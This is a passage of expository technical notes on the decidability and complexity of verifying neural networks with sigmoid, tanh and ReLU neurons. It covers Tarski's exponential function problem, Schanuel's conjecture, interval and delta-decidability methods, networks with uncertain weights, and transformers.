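Multiplying two unknown whole numbers is different. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no such algorithm exists. To see what this does to a maximum, let p be a polynomial in whole-number variables and consider

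v = ReLU(1 − |p|)

If p is 0 for some choice of the variables, the maximum of v is 1. Otherwise |p| is always at least 1 and the maximum is 0. An algorithm that computed this maximum for every p, even with an error of 0.4, would solve Hilbert's tenth problem. Trying one choice after another finds a solution if there is one, but never ends if there is none.

Limits on the variables remove the problem. If a loan has at most 360 instalments of at most a million cents each, there are 360 million combinations, and a solver could in principle try them all.

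### Sigmoid and tanh neurons

A sigmoid neuron replaces max(0, y) with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a tanh neuron uses a similar curve from −1 to 1:

```
sigmoid(y) = e^y / (e^y + 1)
tanh(y)    = (e^y − e^(−y)) / (e^y + e^(−y))
```

Tarski asked whether his theorem still holds if statements may also contain the exponential function e^y. This is Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to a question about neural networks. An algorithm that always decides verification exists for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU neurons exactly when one exists for Tarski's problem. (NLReLU is a less common neuron that outputs ln(ReLU(y) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm.)

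They illustrate the easier direction with a toy network. It has three inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one sigmoid neuron, and the query asks whether its output can lie between 1 and 2:

```
y1 = x1 − x2      z1 = ReLU(y1)
y2 = x2 − x3      z2 = ReLU(y2)
y3 = z1 − z2      z3 = sigmoid(y3)
output = 4·z3     1 ≤ output ≤ 2
```

Only the sigmoid needs translating. The equation z3 = sigmoid(y3) becomes

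(e^y3 + 1)·z3 = e^y3

and the query now contains nothing but sums, products, comparisons and exponentials. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore answer it. (The answer is yes, since the output is 2 when all inputs are 0.) The network's largest output is 4e/(e + 1), about 2.924, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Unlike √2, this number is not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

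The other direction is more surprising. It has to express every product and exponential through a network whose weights are constants. Isac and colleagues start with the logarithm. For a number r between 0 and 1, the query asks for an a whose sigmoid is r and a b whose tanh is r, which in effect runs the two neurons backwards:

```
sigmoid(a) = r    gives   a = ln(r) − ln(1 − r)
tanh(b) = r       gives  2b = ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r)
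c = NLReLU(r)     gives   c = ln(1 + r)

a − 2b + c = ln(r)
```

For r of 1 or more, NLReLU(r − 1) equals ln(r). Logarithms turn products into sums, so for positive numbers p·q = s holds exactly when ln(p) + ln(q) = ln(s). Zero and negative numbers need separate cases. The exponential is the inverse of the logarithm, so exp(x) = y holds exactly when ln(y) = x.

A verification query is only about whether a counterexample exists, while Tarski's problem allows any alternation of "for all" and "there is". Isac and colleagues close this remaining gap with a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie about the function e^(1/(1 + x²)). An algorithm can rewrite any statement about this function as one that uses only "there is", and deciding those statements is enough to decide Tarski's problem.

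The second direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make verification decidable, but a negative answer would not prove it undecidable. Isac and colleagues hoped to remove this dependence, but the 2026 lecture notes still include NLReLU in the equivalence.

### Ties and Schanuel's conjecture

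The difficulty is deciding whether two expressions with exponentials are equal. A computer can calculate both to more and more digits, which will eventually reveal any difference but can never prove that they are equal. A rule such as "the output never exceeds 2" can depend on such an equality, as the toy network's output of 2 shows.

Stephen Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, is that exponentials satisfy no unexpected equations. If none of n complex numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then among those numbers and their exponentials there are at least n that are not connected by any polynomial equation with integer coefficients. The conjecture would imply, for example, that no such equation connects e and π.

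Tarski asked whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable, and Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it is if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof. It shows that, under the conjecture, a simple list of axioms proves or refutes every statement of the theory. The axioms describe a number system that has no definable gaps and whose exponential function is its own derivative. An algorithm can then decide a statement by going through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves or refutes it. The real numbers satisfy the axioms whether or not the conjecture holds, so anything the algorithm proves is correct. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm always finishes.

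Several famous problems were solved in 2026, so the status of Tarski's problem and Schanuel's conjecture should be given with a date. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still gave the positive answer to Tarski's problem as a conjecture. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would have settled it, but Berarducci and Gallinaro were still assuming Schanuel's conjecture in March. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results that an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, has no entry on Tarski's problem in its logic section and no number theory section, where a proof of Schanuel's conjecture would belong.

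Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, had already derived decidability for sigmoid networks from Schanuel's conjecture. They also announced a proof without the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer. That proof requires e raised to each bias, and e raised to each input limit divided by a whole number, to be rational. But e raised to any nonzero rational number is irrational. Computers store biases and input limits as rational numbers, so a stored network fails the condition if any of them is nonzero. A designer could meet the condition by replacing a bias of 0.7, for example, with ln(2), about 0.693, but would then be verifying a slightly different network.

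Adding sine to products and exponentials makes the problem undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, so the constraints can encode Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. This argument requires x to have an unbounded range, so it does not apply to the bounded angles in a power grid.

### An interval instead of a number

Users who can accept a small error do not have to wait for an answer to Tarski's problem. Take the function

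h(x) = sigmoid(x) − x/5

for x between 0 and 4. Its slope is never steeper than 0.2 in either direction. If a computer evaluates h at 401 points that are 0.01 apart, every x is within 0.005 of one of them, so the largest value it finds is at most 0.001 below the true maximum. The same works for any network with smooth neurons and limited inputs, because the weights limit how steep the function can be. But ten inputs with 401 points each already need about 10²⁶ evaluations, so practical methods divide the problem differently.

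Piecewise-linear bounds let the user keep an OMT or mixed-integer solver. Between 0 and 4 the sigmoid bends downwards, so straight lines joining its points at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie below the curve, and the tangents at those points lie above it. The solver maximises twice:

| In place of the sigmoid | Maximum of h | At x |
|---|---|---|
| Lines below the curve | 0.53106 | 1 |
| Tangents above the curve | 0.53226 | 0.645 |

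The result is an interval that contains the true maximum, about 0.53112. Halving the width of the pieces makes the interval about a quarter as wide but gives the solver more cases to check. In a deep network, errors from one layer enter the next, so the interval widens with depth.

Ivanov and colleagues tested this piecewise-linear method against their own tool, Verisig. The sigmoid's slope at any point is s·(1 − s), where s is its value there, so Verisig can treat each layer as a process that follows a differential equation. Flow*, an existing tool for such processes, then computes a region that contains all possible outputs, which again bounds the maximum. At similar precision, the piecewise-linear method was faster on small networks and on those with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly.

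Delta-decidability includes a tolerance in the problem itself, a small number δ that the user chooses. The solver returns either "unsatisfiable", which is exact, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that some values satisfy the constraints once each is loosened by δ. If both are true, the solver may return either. Ivanov and colleagues show that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable in this sense, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

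Suppose the user asks whether the output ever falls by 0.01 or more, with δ = 0.001, and the solver loosens only this threshold. "Unsatisfiable" proves that the largest fall is below 0.01, and "δ-satisfiable" proves that it is at least 0.009. Bisection using these answers can narrow the maximum only to an interval slightly wider than δ. If the solver also loosens the equations of the neurons, a later weight of 500 can turn an error of 0.001 in one neuron into an error of 0.5, so the user should again run the network on the returned pair.

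Strict monotonicity rules fit this scheme badly. Every pair with x = x′ has a violation of 0, so loosening the query "v > 0" always makes it satisfiable. The solver may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" even for a monotonic network. The user has to ask a weaker question, such as whether the output ever falls by more than 0.01.

With a tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid networks, as it is for ReLU networks, so smooth neurons make decidability uncertain only for the exact problem.

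### A sigmoid at the output

Many classifiers are ReLU networks except for a single sigmoid at the end, which turns a raw score into a probability. For a fixed-input query, the user can drop the sigmoid, as with softmax, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The monotone envelope of the probabilities is therefore the sigmoid of the envelope of the scores, so COMET can work with scores throughout. The sigmoid also doesn't affect whether the network is monotonic.

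The size of a violation in a pair query does depend on it. Here are two pairs at which the score falls although it should rise:

| Pair | Scores | Fall in score | Probabilities | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 4 | 4 | 0.9997 and 0.9820 | 0.018 |
| B | 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.7311 and 0.2689 | 0.462 |

A solver that maximises the fall in score returns pair A. Pair B's score falls half as much, but its probability falls 26 times as much because the sigmoid is steep near a score of 0 and almost flat far from it. Pair B also changes the predicted class.

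The largest fall in score, 4, still bounds the largest fall in probability. A fall of 4 lowers the probability most when the score goes from 2 to −2, which lowers it by 0.762. Pair A lowers the probability by 0.018, so the largest fall is between 0.018 and 0.762, but this interval is too wide to be useful.

Linear queries can narrow the range that contains the largest fall in probability. For a series of thresholds t, the user asks for the lowest score f(x′) among all pairs in which f(x) is at least t. Each answer gives a pair with a known fall, and it also bounds the fall for every pair whose first score lies between this threshold and the next. If the probability rises by 0.01 from one threshold to the next, about 100 queries locate the largest fall to within 0.01. Each query is an ordinary OMT problem with exact arithmetic.

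Local robustness is an intermediate case. Suppose the score at the given input is 2, and permitted changes can move it anywhere from −1 to 6. Raising the score by 4 increases the probability by only 0.117, while lowering it by 3 decreases the probability by 0.612. The user therefore needs both the highest and the lowest score, and should convert them to probabilities before comparing the changes.

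### Weights that are not exactly known

All the methods so far treat the weights as constants. But analogue chips store each weight only approximately, and radiation or a deliberate attack can change weights in memory. A verifier must then check whether any combination of weights within the tolerance and a permitted input breaks the rule.

This multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, even in a network without activation functions. Wurm shows how much that changes. In a simplified version of his construction, the input is always 1, and two weights a and b can each lie between 0.5 and 2. The network uses b twice, once to multiply the input and once to multiply the value a, so its outputs are a, b and a·b. The rule fails if

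```
a = 2b
a·b = 1
```

Both lines are linear equations in the outputs. Together they require b² = 0.5, so the only weights that break the rule are a = √2 and b = √0.5. A fixed ReLU network that breaks a linear rule always has a rational counterexample, but here the only counterexample is irrational.

By combining many such equations, Wurm proves that the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that reduce to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is therefore decidable, by Tarski's theorem, and at least as hard as any problem in NP. If the weights are fixed and the same networks have no activation functions, a linear program solves it. Narrowing the permitted ranges does not make the worst case easier, because the proof still works when they shrink as the network grows.

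A user therefore cannot simply add the weights as variables to a mixed-integer program. Wurm's theorem rules out reformulating the problem as a mixed-integer program of reasonable size, unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP. Interval arithmetic over the weights still gives a valid upper bound on the violation.

The proof requires the network to use a weight in two places, as convolutional networks do. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when every uncertain weight appears only once, or when only a single weight is uncertain.

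Repair also has unknown weights, and it adds a second quantifier, since the question is whether some choice of weights makes every input obey the rule. Wurm places this question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the new weights must come from a finite grid. If the weights can be any real numbers in a range, the question becomes a "there is, for all" statement about polynomials. A result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* places statements of this form in the counting hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose problems can be solved with polynomial memory.

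### Products and repetition inside the network

Wurm also explains that a Euclidean distance is harmless because it appears once, at the end, whereas products inside a network cause problems because they build on each other from layer to layer. If each layer squares the output of the one before, ten layers turn x into x¹⁰²⁴.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain such products even when their weights are fixed. An attention layer multiplies numbers computed from one part of the input by numbers from another. It then applies softmax, which uses exponentials, and multiplies the results by further numbers from the input. For a fixed input length, a query about a transformer built from these operations and ReLU layers uses only sums, products, comparisons and exponentials, so it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. If ReLU replaces softmax, the exponentials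 disappear and Tarski's theorem is enough. Neither the equivalence of Isac and colleagues nor Wurm's completeness theorem covers transformers, so these results give no matching lower bound. If the inputs are bounded, the maximum is still computable to any chosen tolerance.

Decidability can depend more on input length than on the arithmetic. A recurrent network reads a sequence by applying the same layer to each symbol in turn. The lecture notes prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network, with ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output, gives a score of at least one half to some sequence when there is no limit on length. The sigmoid doesn't cause the undecidability, because a probability of one half corresponds to a raw score of 0. If the sequences have at most 100 steps, the user can write out the layer 100 times, and the query is again about an ordinary ReLU network.
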